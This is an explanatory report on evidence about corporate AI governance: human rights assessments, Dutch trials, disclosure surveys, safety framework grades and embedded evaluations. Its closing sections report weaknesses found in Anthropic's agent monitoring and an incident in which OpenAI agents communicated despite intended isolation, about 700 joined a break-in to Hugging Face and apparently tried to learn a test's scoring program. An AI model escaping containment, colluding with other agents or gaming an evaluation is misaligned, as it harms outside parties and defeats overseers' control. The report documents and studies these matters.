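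BSR made recommendations on each of these risks. Google launched the tool on 30 October 2019. *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019), written by two Google product managers, describes the safeguards.

| BSR's recommendation | Google's launch announcement |
|---|---|
| Include only people who deliberately sought a public role | A fixed list of people such as actors and athletes, which customers cannot extend |
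| Let celebrities opt out | A request form |
| Decide which customers may buy the tool | A manual review of each customer and its intended use |
| Limit the footage that customers may search | Professionally produced video only, with extra terms of service |
| Discuss real uses and possible misuse with customers regularly | Not mentioned |

The close match is the best evidence in these cases that an assessment changed a product. It isn't conclusive, because BSR worked alongside Google's product team and some recommendations may describe plans the team already had. A dated design from before the assessment would show how much BSR added.

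The announcement leaves out BSR's recommendation to hold regular discussions, the one most likely to uncover misuse. Google's four safeguards mainly control who can buy the tool, whom it can recognise and what customers promise to do with it. BSR proposed the discussions because Google has little insight into how customers use the tool once they have it. *Respecting rights*, a later Google blog post, credits the assessment with helping the company build a product in a sensitive area. It doesn't report how many customers Google turned away, how many celebrities opted out or whether anyone misused the tool, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards reduced harm.

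BSR also did not assess the tool's accuracy. It warned that such tools may recognise people of some races more reliably than others, but Google reviewed the performance data separately. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if someone brings the two reviews together. Without the test results, an assessment of the hiring agent would have listed discrimination as a possibility but missed the agent's higher error rate for applicants with foreign qualifications.

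### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook commissioned its Myanmar assessment after the harm had occurred and United Nations investigators had found that genocide took place, according to Latonero and Agarwal (2021) in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*. They describe how officials, military figures and prominent monks used the platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The government, for example, posted pictures of dead children and falsely blamed the Rohingya. More than 650,000 Rohingya fled the country after a military-led attack on their villages.

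BSR carried out this assessment too, and Facebook announced it in November 2018. Latonero and Agarwal call it a failure because it did not adequately examine the most serious effects of Facebook's presence and product in the country. They think the usual methods, which assessors developed over decades in industries such as mining and clothing, don't suit AI. In their view, assessors should also study a system's technical performance, how the company earns money from it and how people use it in that society. For a social network, this would include examining which posts the software showed people and why, as well as what users wrote.

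Assessors who arrive late can study past harm instead of predicting it, but they can't prevent it, and the company may already have a large business to defend. Latonero and Agarwal recommend a baseline assessment early in a product's life, with regular updates. Early assessors might still have failed to foresee the scale of the violence in Myanmar, but Facebook would have had more freedom to delay or limit the service.

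Facebook later commissioned assessments for Indonesia, Cambodia and Sri Lanka. This was a real response, because it changed where the company looked for harm, but it is much weaker evidence that the company changed how its product worked in those countries.

### Microsoft's work for law enforcement

In June 2021, a Catholic religious order filed a shareholder resolution asking Microsoft for an independent assessment of its business with police, immigration authorities and other government customers. Microsoft had paused sales of facial recognition to police departments at the time but still sold other programs to law enforcement, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (2021). Microsoft agreed to the assessment in October 2021, and the shareholders withdrew their resolution.

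The result was *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies*, by the American law firm Foley Hoag. It appeared in June 2023, about half a year late. As its full title makes clear, the assessment covers only technologies that Microsoft licenses to US law enforcement, but BSR cites it as an assessment of "Enterprise Cloud and AI", which can make it look like a general review.

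Much of what followed was an argument about whether Microsoft had contributed to harm, and so owed a remedy, or was only linked to it. The assessors concluded that Microsoft was "at most" directly linked to harm from the use of its cloud services. Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, by a non-profit organisation that advises activist shareholders, objects that they ignored guidance from the UN's B-Tech project. That guidance lists factors to consider:

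- whether the company's decisions made the harmful use possible;
- whether its design or marketing encouraged that use;
- whether it knew, or should have known, about the risk and did nothing.

Open MIC's strongest example is the New York police's Domain Awareness System, which combines cameras, licence plate readers and radiation sensors. Open MIC says Microsoft developed and maintains it. The assessors had concluded that Microsoft would not be contributing to harm unless it was more involved in developing the products, so the dispute depends largely on how much of this system was Microsoft's work. Open MIC is right that the assessors should have gone through the UN factors one by one, though it claims only that doing so might have changed their conclusion.

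The assessors also compared cloud platforms and AI to building materials, which people can use for any purpose. The comparison makes sense for a general tool that a customer adapts without help. It works less well for a service the supplier keeps running. A cloud company, or a company that hosts a customer's agent, can suspend the customer's account, but a steelmaker can't take back the steel in a bridge.

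Open MIC nevertheless supported the assessors' recommendations and asked Microsoft to publish a timetable for carrying them out. Critics say in a statement on Microsoft's investor website that one of Foley Hoag's recommendations was to assess the company's military contracts, and that Microsoft has not publicly confirmed doing so.

In 2025, Microsoft commissioned an outside investigation into the use of its technology by Israel's defence ministry. The critics argue that Microsoft acted only after press reports and protests by employees and the public, which they take as evidence that its own checks had missed serious risks. Microsoft might have found the problem sooner if it had assessed its military contracts in 2023, but it might also have lacked the necessary information. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* explains that the investigators used only the company's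 own business data and never opened the ministry's content. This protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents investigators from looking directly at what a customer has stored, even when the inquiry concerns that customer alone.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

BSR's 2025 assessment of generative AI covers the entire industry, from the companies that supply training data to users. No single company commissioned it to examine a product. BSR based it on published research, interviews and unpublished assessments of generative AI products that it had carried out over the previous two years.

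BSR's findings apply to agents more directly than those of the other cases. Like Reed and colleagues, BSR finds that the companies closest to the harm often lack the technical skill to correct it. Model developers have the skill, but they can't block everything that might be harmful somewhere, because the same output may be acceptable elsewhere. BSR therefore recommends that when a remedy requires several companies, one of them act as the single point of contact for the person harmed. An applicant rejected by the hiring agent could then complain to the employer, and the employer would have to pursue the supplier.

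Because the report covers a whole industry, BSR could discuss the severity of harms only in general terms. It usually also estimates how likely each harm is, but found this less informative for a whole industry. The recommendations are addressed to types of company, such as "deployers", so no particular manager has to accept or reject them. Companies can use the report as a source of questions for their own assessments, but not as a substitute for them.

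Microsoft has since reported doing its own assessment of how it develops and deploys generative AI, in a statement on Australia's modern slavery register. It also mentions there a separate assessment of human rights issues across its operations, supply chain and services.

### Trials in Dutch government

Dutch public bodies have tested the assessment process itself. Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a long questionnaire, for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A team with legal, technical and other backgrounds works through questions about an algorithm's purpose and data, how staff will use it and which rights it affects.

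*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 FRAIA trials held in 2023 at municipalities, provinces and national bodies such as the tax administration. One, on generative AI, was unfinished when the report came out. The standard format was five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with an outside moderator. Between three and 20 people attended each session, and the report recommends four to eight.

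Five hours was enough for many cases but too short for several. The facilitators disagreed about how much could be achieved in that time. Those from Rijks ICT Gilde, a government technology unit, found that there was often only time to discuss matters such as data quality in the abstract. The Utrecht team thought it was up to each organisation to investigate further afterwards.

With a group of the recommended size, a five-hour assessment takes 20 to 40 hours of staff time, not counting preparation. If Salesforce had six people assess each of the roughly 610 proposals it reviewed in a year, it would need about 18,300 hours, or about ten full-time employees. A large company could afford that. The more expensive part of a full human rights impact assessment is finding and interviewing the people affected, and the Dutch format leaves little room for it.

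Participants liked the process but found it slow. Straatman and colleagues write that people who doubted its usefulness were always pleasantly surprised, and that many valued hearing how colleagues in other roles made decisions. Most organisations thought that some questions were unclear, and the vast majority said that the process overlapped with the data protection assessment they already had to do.

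This praise should be treated with caution. The organisations volunteered, and Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this made the trials less likely to include a very risky or controversial algorithm. Utrecht University wrote the questionnaire, moderated about half of the trials, helped to collect the feedback and offers a course for people who want to run such sessions. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a journal article on the trials, discloses that the interior ministry funded them and that the university unit where its authors work helped to run them.

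The report doesn't include a count of how many decisions changed, and Utrecht could hardly have counted them for its trials because in principle it had no access to the completed questionnaires. In some cases the discussion exposed ethical problems so serious that the team had to take the case back to those responsible, which is the closest the report comes to a result. One participant also said the process had revealed issues the organisation needed to act on. The report doesn't give the number of such cases or describe what the organisations did about them.

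Changes were less likely because almost all the organisations brought an algorithm that they had already built or were using, so the team was mostly checking whether earlier choices had been sound. Some organisations had not decided what the assessment was for or who would receive it. Straatman and colleagues recommend settling in advance whether the result will inform a decision and who will make that decision. A finding of disproportionate harm is a reason to revise or stop an algorithm, but they warn against treating the absence of such a finding as approval to go ahead.

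Earlier trials of the same questionnaire in Dutch national institutions went less smoothly. For *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab interviewed 15 people who develop or assess AI in Dutch public institutions. They report that the questionnaire took much longer than planned and that legal and privacy officers joined late. Data scientists found it vague; for example, it gave no specific measure of bias. Teams also struggled to choose between a more effective system and a slightly less effective one that intruded less on people's rights, and the process did not specify who should decide. These findings come from only a few interviews.

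Both studies found that teams need a skilled moderator. The teams that Skoric and colleagues describe had some initial training but asked for someone to keep the discussion moving, whereas every later trial had an outside moderator, which may explain much of the difference in time. A company that gives the questionnaire to a product team without a moderator should expect an experience closer to that of the earlier teams.

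### Who paid, and who was asked

In all of these cases, the company being assessed paid for or commissioned the work. Google funded BSR's assessment, although BSR kept editorial control. BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so it depends on the industry it assesses, and its 2025 report thanks staff of OpenAI and Google for their input. Microsoft hired Foley Hoag, which helped design the structure of its own report. The firm has real expertise, as it helped draft the Guiding Principles. But JD Supra's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies*, a web page that introduces the report, calls Microsoft "a human rights leader among technology companies", which sounds more like marketing than an assessor's finding.

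Although Microsoft paid for the assessment, Foley Hoag reported that civil society groups thought the company's lack of transparency damaged its credibility on human rights. The assessors did not find that Microsoft had contributed to harm, which is the finding that could have damaged the company most. They may have been right, but a reader can't rule out that their client's interests influenced them. The critics have interests too. Open MIC, which the assessors interviewed, helped write the shareholder resolution. A company could address some of these doubts by letting shareholders or affected groups help choose the assessor and by publishing the contract.

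The cases are weaker on consultation. Open MIC's *Microsoft Agrees to Human Rights Review in Deals With Law Enforcement, Government* reports that when Microsoft agreed to its assessment, Open MIC's director welcomed the company's promise to seek input from affected people. Open MIC's later account of the interviews lists investors, human rights groups, people in government agencies and Microsoft staff, but doesn't mention anyone whom the police had watched or immigration authorities had tried to deport. Some of the human rights groups may have spoken for them, which the Guiding Principles allow when direct contact isn't possible.

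In its summary of the assessment for Google, BSR lists consultation with potentially affected people as part of its method, but doesn't say whom the assessors spoke to or how many. For its 2025 report, BSR consulted academics, technical experts and civil society groups. In the earlier Dutch trials, institutions were wary of involving outsiders and had no process for doing so. Some organisations in the later trials asked what a citizens' panel would add.

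A panel could add facts that the organisation doesn't have. Recruiters and engineers can explain how the hiring agent reads a diploma, but an applicant is more likely to know that two universities in her country have almost the same name and that employers often confuse them. Readers can't tell from an assessment's name whether anyone consulted people like her. BSR called its work for Google a "human rights assessment" in the title of the summary, while Google called the same work a "human rights impact assessment" in its blog post.

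### The dispute over confidentiality

Latonero and Agarwal ask whether these assessments reduce harm or amount to "ethics washing", which lets a company hide behind an appearance of diligence. The suspicion is reasonable because a company gains some credit just by announcing an assessment, even if it doesn't reveal the findings. It can also hire different assessors next time if it dislikes the result.

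One argument for confidential assessments is that they change products in ways outsiders never see. Most of BSR's assessments for technology companies are unpublished, according to its *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade*. Confidentiality may make engineers more open about faults. It also lets assessors examine a product before its launch, and keeps a detailed list of weaknesses from people who could exploit them. The Google case gives the argument some support, since BSR could work on the design before the public knew about the tool.

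The Google case also shows that a company can keep an assessment confidential while it designs a product and publish the main points at launch. Without the summary, outsiders would not know that BSR had recommended the opt-out. Some organisations have gone further and published full assessments. BSR's guide points to those of Meta's encryption, Ericsson's 5G technology, the streaming service Twitch and Wikimedia's free knowledge projects. These organisations also had critics and confidential information, so an AI company that publishes nothing should have to explain why its case is different.

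The reply also can't be tested when assessments are unpublished, because outsiders can't tell whether an assessment transformed a product or changed nothing. BSR drew on its confidential work for the 2025 report, so some of the lessons are public, but readers can't trace them to a product or check whether the company followed the advice. A company's announcement shows only that the assessment took place. Since only the company has evidence of the effects, it should have to produce some before claiming that the assessment made a difference.

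Even after Microsoft published its full report, critics couldn't tell whether the company had followed the report's advice on military contracts. A short list of recommendations, with the company's response to each and a progress report a year later, would have been more useful to them than more pages of analysis. Google's summary provides the first part of this by stating what Google intended to do about most of the recommendations.

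The list for the hiring agent might fit on one page. The employer could report that recruiters now check every rejection, that it decided not to let the agent use social media profiles, and that it is still waiting for the supplier to correct how the agent reads certain diplomas. None of this would expose an applicant's data or help an attacker, and a rejected applicant could use it to ask whether anyone had checked her application.

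## Surveys and counts of what companies do and disclose

A few published assessments can show how the process works, but not how many companies use it. Researchers estimate that number by surveying companies or by coding public documents, which means recording what the documents say under fixed headings. Surveys can reveal unpublished practices, but only willing companies respond, and outsiders can rarely check their answers. Coding includes companies that ignore surveys, but it can't distinguish a company that does good work without disclosing it from one that does nothing.

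In a survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey in June and July 2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. That figure measures adoption, not how companies control agents, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. They also provide the best count of what developers disclose about controlling agents.

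### The AI Agent Index

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose agents that were open to the public and either popular or made by a prominent company. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five work mainly in a browser or on a device, and 13 are platforms for automating business tasks. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using public information available by 31 December 2025, and did not test how the agents behave. Each researcher handled certain fields for all the agents, which helps keep the standard consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry.

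Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments, so most entries are based on public material alone.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. For 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), the researchers found no public information. In the other fields, they found nothing in only about 8% of cases. Business platforms had the largest safety gap, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one each. (The university's press release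 gives slightly different percentages and puts browser agents first. These are the paper's figures.)

The more specific findings matter most to a company that is choosing an agent:

- Four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests.
- For 23, there was no information on testing by third parties.
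- Four agents that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them, among them HubSpot's Breeze.

Even the count of system cards depends on the definition, because a case study in the same paper counts only two agents with a dedicated card. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary by the same team, reports that 13 agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and that developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. Leon Staufer, the lead author, says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by describing the underlying model. A buyer learns little from such a description, because the same model can be safe in one product and easy to hijack in another.

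Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents. A blank field for any of the others may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody looked for problems.

### What has changed since the end of 2025

The largest developers now publish more about how their models behave as agents. System cards from 2026 include attacks on browser agents and tests in realistic office settings. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about monitoring their models' written reasoning. It singles out OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first from any developer to report, as part of a standard release, how much a monitor benefits from reading the model's reasoning.

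State laws are also changing what developers have to publish. California's frontier AI law requires the companies it covers to report on risks and safety measures, and New York and Illinois have their own laws.

These changes mostly concern companies that were already the most open. They provide little evidence about the business platforms, which had the largest gap. To find out how many of the 135 empty fields have been filled, someone would have to code the same fields again, and some of the products have since changed.

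### Nearly 3,000 companies and their use of AI

Staufer and colleagues studied products, whereas Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, most of which use AI without developing it. The researchers sampled more companies from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, and within each sector favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. A language model then filled in a questionnaire from the companies' public documents, answering only where it found explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries.

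| What companies report | Share of the 2,972 |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| A data protection impact assessment | 18% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
| A register of AI models | 2.7% |
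| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

In the table, measures are rarer the closer they are to a system in daily use. This is partly because a board committee is easy to mention in an annual report, whereas a register of models is an internal tool that few investors ask about. The table therefore exaggerates the difference between what boards do and what happens below them, but some of that difference is probably real.

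The 7% figure for HRIAs is a share of the whole sample, or about 208 companies, as the report's later chapters make clear. The page of key statistics can also be read as 7% of the companies that do any assessment, which would be about 59.

Most companies that report an impact assessment don't report a policy on human oversight. Of the 836 companies that report an assessment, about 240 (28.7%) also report an oversight policy.

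Especially few companies report safeguards that would apply to the hiring agent. Of the 447 companies that say they use AI tools in personnel work, 7.4%, or about 33, say they consult staff responsible for diversity and inclusion on AI projects. Across the whole sample, 9% report controls against bias, and only 2% of that group, or about five companies, name a third-party audit as one of them.

Counts this small are sensitive to coding mistakes. If the language model wrongly credited 2% of companies with a register of AI models, about 59 of the roughly 80 recorded registers would be false. The instruction to accept only explicit evidence should keep such mistakes rare, but it also makes the model more likely to miss registers that companies describe vaguely. Both kinds of error have much less effect on the broad findings, such as the 40% of companies with board oversight.

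### Human rights assessments at 200 technology companies

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental conduct, applied a stricter test to HRIAs in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, which covers 200 technology companies. Of these, 77 had published principles for ethical AI, 41 had included respect for human rights in their principles, and 24 had explained how they govern AI internally. None had shown proof of a comprehensive HRIA of the AI systems it developed, bought or used.

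Some of the companies said they carry out human rights impact assessments, but they rarely disclosed the scope, the groups of people affected, the AI functions examined or the results. When a company omits these details, readers can't tell whether it assessed one chatbot or every product it sells, or whether it considered groups such as applicants with foreign diplomas.

The alliance thinks only Microsoft's assessment of its work for US law enforcement comes close to its criteria. Microsoft published that report in full, so the article's subheading, that none of the companies discloses its HRIA results, is a little too strong. The finding that no company has published an assessment covering its AI systems as a whole still holds. That standard is demanding, because a company could do excellent assessments of its three riskiest products and still fail it.

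Progress has also slowed. Nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. The alliance expected mandatory assessments in the EU to push companies further in 2026, but the EU has since postponed those duties to December 2027.

### Grading the developers' safety frameworks

Checking whether a policy contains an element is easier than judging whether that element is any good. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI among nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects them to release decisions.

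The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its July 2026 index covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The domain for safety frameworks has four criteria, which come from the non-profit organisation SaferAI:

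- whether the company looks for risks systematically;
- whether it turns the risk it will tolerate into measurable thresholds;
- whether it has safeguards for each risk and keeps monitoring them;
- whether someone clearly owns each risk and someone independent checks.

The overall score averages all six domains, on a scale where A is 4.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
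|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Only the first four companies and xAI have published a safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- without one because reviewers gave them some credit for signing general commitments and having safety teams.

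The reviewers mainly complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative and that binding authority and independent oversight are weak, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

The institute also sent the companies 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and their replies added to what the institute could learn from reading documents. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing fits with its internal use of a model, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". For agents that write code and run experiments inside the company, the risk therefore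 began before outside testing was complete.

The grades are informed opinions more than measurements. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to matter. Some indicators also reflect the institute's outlook, including whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to endorse that call and still have a good safety framework, which is a reason to look at the domain grades before the total.

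*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It gives supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, which makes it easier to check and lets companies dispute specific readings of their frameworks. However, nuclear safety standards draw on decades of failure data, and AI developers may not yet be able to meet some of the criteria.

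Detailed criteria still leave room for judgement. Besides its audit, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* sets out a scoring scale from 1 to 5, but it defines only the two ends and acknowledges that scores in the middle reflect its authors' judgement. Graders also have to record which version of a policy they graded. The title of *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of developers' safety frameworks, refers to changes that companies make without announcing them.

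### Why the figures differ

Seven per cent of companies report HRIAs in one study, and no company shows a comprehensive one in another. Both can be right.

| Study | Who is in it | Evidence | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 widely used agents | Public information and developers' corrections | Any public information on the point |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 mostly larger companies in all sectors | Public documents and companies' own answers | An explicit statement |
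| World Benchmarking Alliance | 200 technology companies | Companies' disclosures | For HRIAs, proof that they were comprehensive |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 model developers | Public evidence and five completed surveys | The reviewers' judgement |

A sentence in an annual report is enough to put a company among the 7%. The World Benchmarking Alliance wanted to see the assessment.

Survey results can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the standard of proof. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found board or committee oversight at 40% of companies, but also cite a Deloitte survey in which only 14% of boards regularly discussed AI. Both figures can be true, because a board can assign AI to its audit committee in one meeting and not discuss it again for a year.

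Larger companies are also more likely to have an AI strategy. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data, 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion have one, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. Independent resources on AI ethics are less common, at 16.4% of the larger companies and 6% of the smaller ones. Because the sample over-represents large companies, the shares among all businesses are probably lower than the sample's overall figures.

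Most of these figures also concern AI in general rather than agents. A company that wrote a human oversight policy for its chatbot in 2023 counts among the 12.4%, even if its new complaints agent sends messages without anyone checking them. The AI Agent Index is specific to agents, but it covers what sellers disclose about their products, so it can't show how customers have set them up.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a practice that a study didn't find and one that a company doesn't have. A study of public documents will find that 7% of companies carry out HRIAs if 28% do and a quarter of those disclose it, or if only 7% do and all of them disclose it. Staufer and colleagues handle this well by writing "None found" where they found no information and "None" only where they confirmed an absence. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO combine the two when they report that 87.6%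 of companies either have no policy on human oversight or don't specify whether they have one. The share without a policy is therefore at most 87.6% and could be much lower.

### Why companies don't publish more

Companies that keep their assessments and test results private usually cite security or confidentiality, as Anthropic and Microsoft have done. Staufer and colleagues also weighed the security risk that their index might guide attackers to weak products. They published it because everything in it was already public and they thought buyers and governments needed the information.

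Companies have a good security reason to withhold the text of a successful attack, but little reason to withhold whether anyone tested the product or how many serious faults are still open. HubSpot, for instance, discloses that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but not how the firm tested it or what it found. Publishing a summary of the findings after repairing the faults would give attackers little help.

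Sellers of agent platforms have a better argument, because they can't evaluate an agent their customer hasn't built yet. But they could test a few typical set-ups, such as an agent that reads email from strangers and can open a customer database, and publish the results with the settings they used. Cost is a more serious obstacle for small companies, which often have no one whose job is to write such reports.

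Openness can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic publishes its policy and the changes to it, so reviewers could criticise it for weakening its pledge to pause. They couldn't criticise a company that never made a pledge in the same way. The Future of Life Institute partly corrects for this by giving low grades to companies that publish nothing, though it acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

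### Disclosure and harm

Suppose two employers use the same hiring agent. The first has an AI strategy, a board committee and a sentence about human rights impact assessments in its annual report, but nobody checks the agent's rejections, and the company wrongly rejects 240 people a month. The second publishes nothing, but its recruiters check every rejection, and it wrongly rejects 60 people a month. A survey that scored the two on their public documents would rank the first employer well above the second.

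The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to measuring harm, in a domain that combines safety benchmarks with a record of incidents. The institute warns that the benchmarks are a minimum and that its evidence probably understates the true harm. The domain also doesn't show whether a company's governance made any difference. In the July index, OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June. Between 11 and 13 July, its models broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers had graded which risks OpenAI tested for and who did the testing, whereas the break-in depended on whether a supposedly sealed test environment was secure. One incident also doesn't prove the grade wrong, since a company that runs more dangerous tests has more opportunities for accidents.

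Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite evidence that governance benefits companies financially. In research by Thomson Reuters, organisations with a visible AI strategy were twice as likely to see revenue grow as a result of AI. But revenue measures only the benefit to the company, and it may have risen while more applicants were wrongly rejected. The link may also exist because successful companies have more time to write strategies.

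A study that linked governance to harm would have to measure what happens to people. Researchers could send applications from invented, qualified candidates to employers with and without a policy on human oversight, and count the rejections. If the true rejection rates were 4% and 6%, they would need at least 1,900 applications in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to compare employers of similar size, or follow the same employers before and after they adopt the policy, because large companies are more likely to have such a policy and differ from small companies in many other ways.

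## Independent examination of company controls

Someone independent has to look inside a company to find out how its controls work from day to day. Researchers can't learn this by reading the company's documents or sending it invented job applications. The available checks differ mainly in how much the examiner can see.

### From certificates to embedded assessments

Certification usually needs the least access. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews a company uses to manage its AI. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff, samples some records and returns for regular checks. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. At the employer with the hiring agent, a certifier could confirm that the agent has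 an owner and that somebody assessed its effects on people. The certificate would not show how many applicants the agent wrongly rejects, because the standard sets no limit on any product's error rate.

In a second kind of check, outside evaluators test the model, usually before release and through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. These tests show what a model can do and how well its refusals hold up. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. Even a thorough test of the model would not show whether the recruiter who is supposed to check its rejections of job applicants does so.

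A compliance audit compares what a company did with what a law or its own policy requires. If the employer's policy requires recruiters to check every rejection, an auditor could draw 100 rejections at random and look for the recruiter's decision in the log. If recruiters had skipped 2% of the checks, the auditor would have an 87% chance of finding at least one gap, but would be more likely to miss rarer lapses. Even if the auditor found a recruiter's click beside all 100 rejections, that would not establish that anyone had read the applications.

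In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. The evaluators could watch the recruiters, ask them why they overturn so few rejections, and have them screen some old applications again.

| Check | Did the company carry out the measure? | Did it change a decision? | Did it reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
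| Certification | Partly, from procedures and sampled records | Seldom visible | No |
| Outside model test | Only for safeguards in the model itself | Only if the company acts on the result | No, though it can show what harm is possible |
| Compliance audit | Yes, within the limits of the sample | Sometimes, if the records include refusals and delays | No |
| Embedded assessment | Yes, for the systems in scope | Yes, if evaluators can see how people decide | Partly, if they can compare results over time |

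### One evaluator at Anthropic

The evaluator METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. David Rein of METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic fixed before METR published its account. In METR's view, none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

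METR also reviewed an unredacted version of that risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. A document review can test an argument, but it would probably have missed some of what Rein found. According to Charnock and colleagues, who proposed in September 2026 that embedded assessments be used more widely, METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

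Anthropic closed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR identified it during the visit. Nobody can tell whether this prevented any harm, because the gap might never have led to any. The assessment was small, with one person examining some of Anthropic's controls, and METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR's public account doesn't describe any formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a fault.

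### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

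The evaluators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.

The evaluators had planned to stay for two days. For the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they noted the limitations of the data in their draft reports. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set for the last visit. METR writes that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report. The public account would have been much weaker if OpenAI had held the evaluators to the original two days.

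They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying more to learn how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers.

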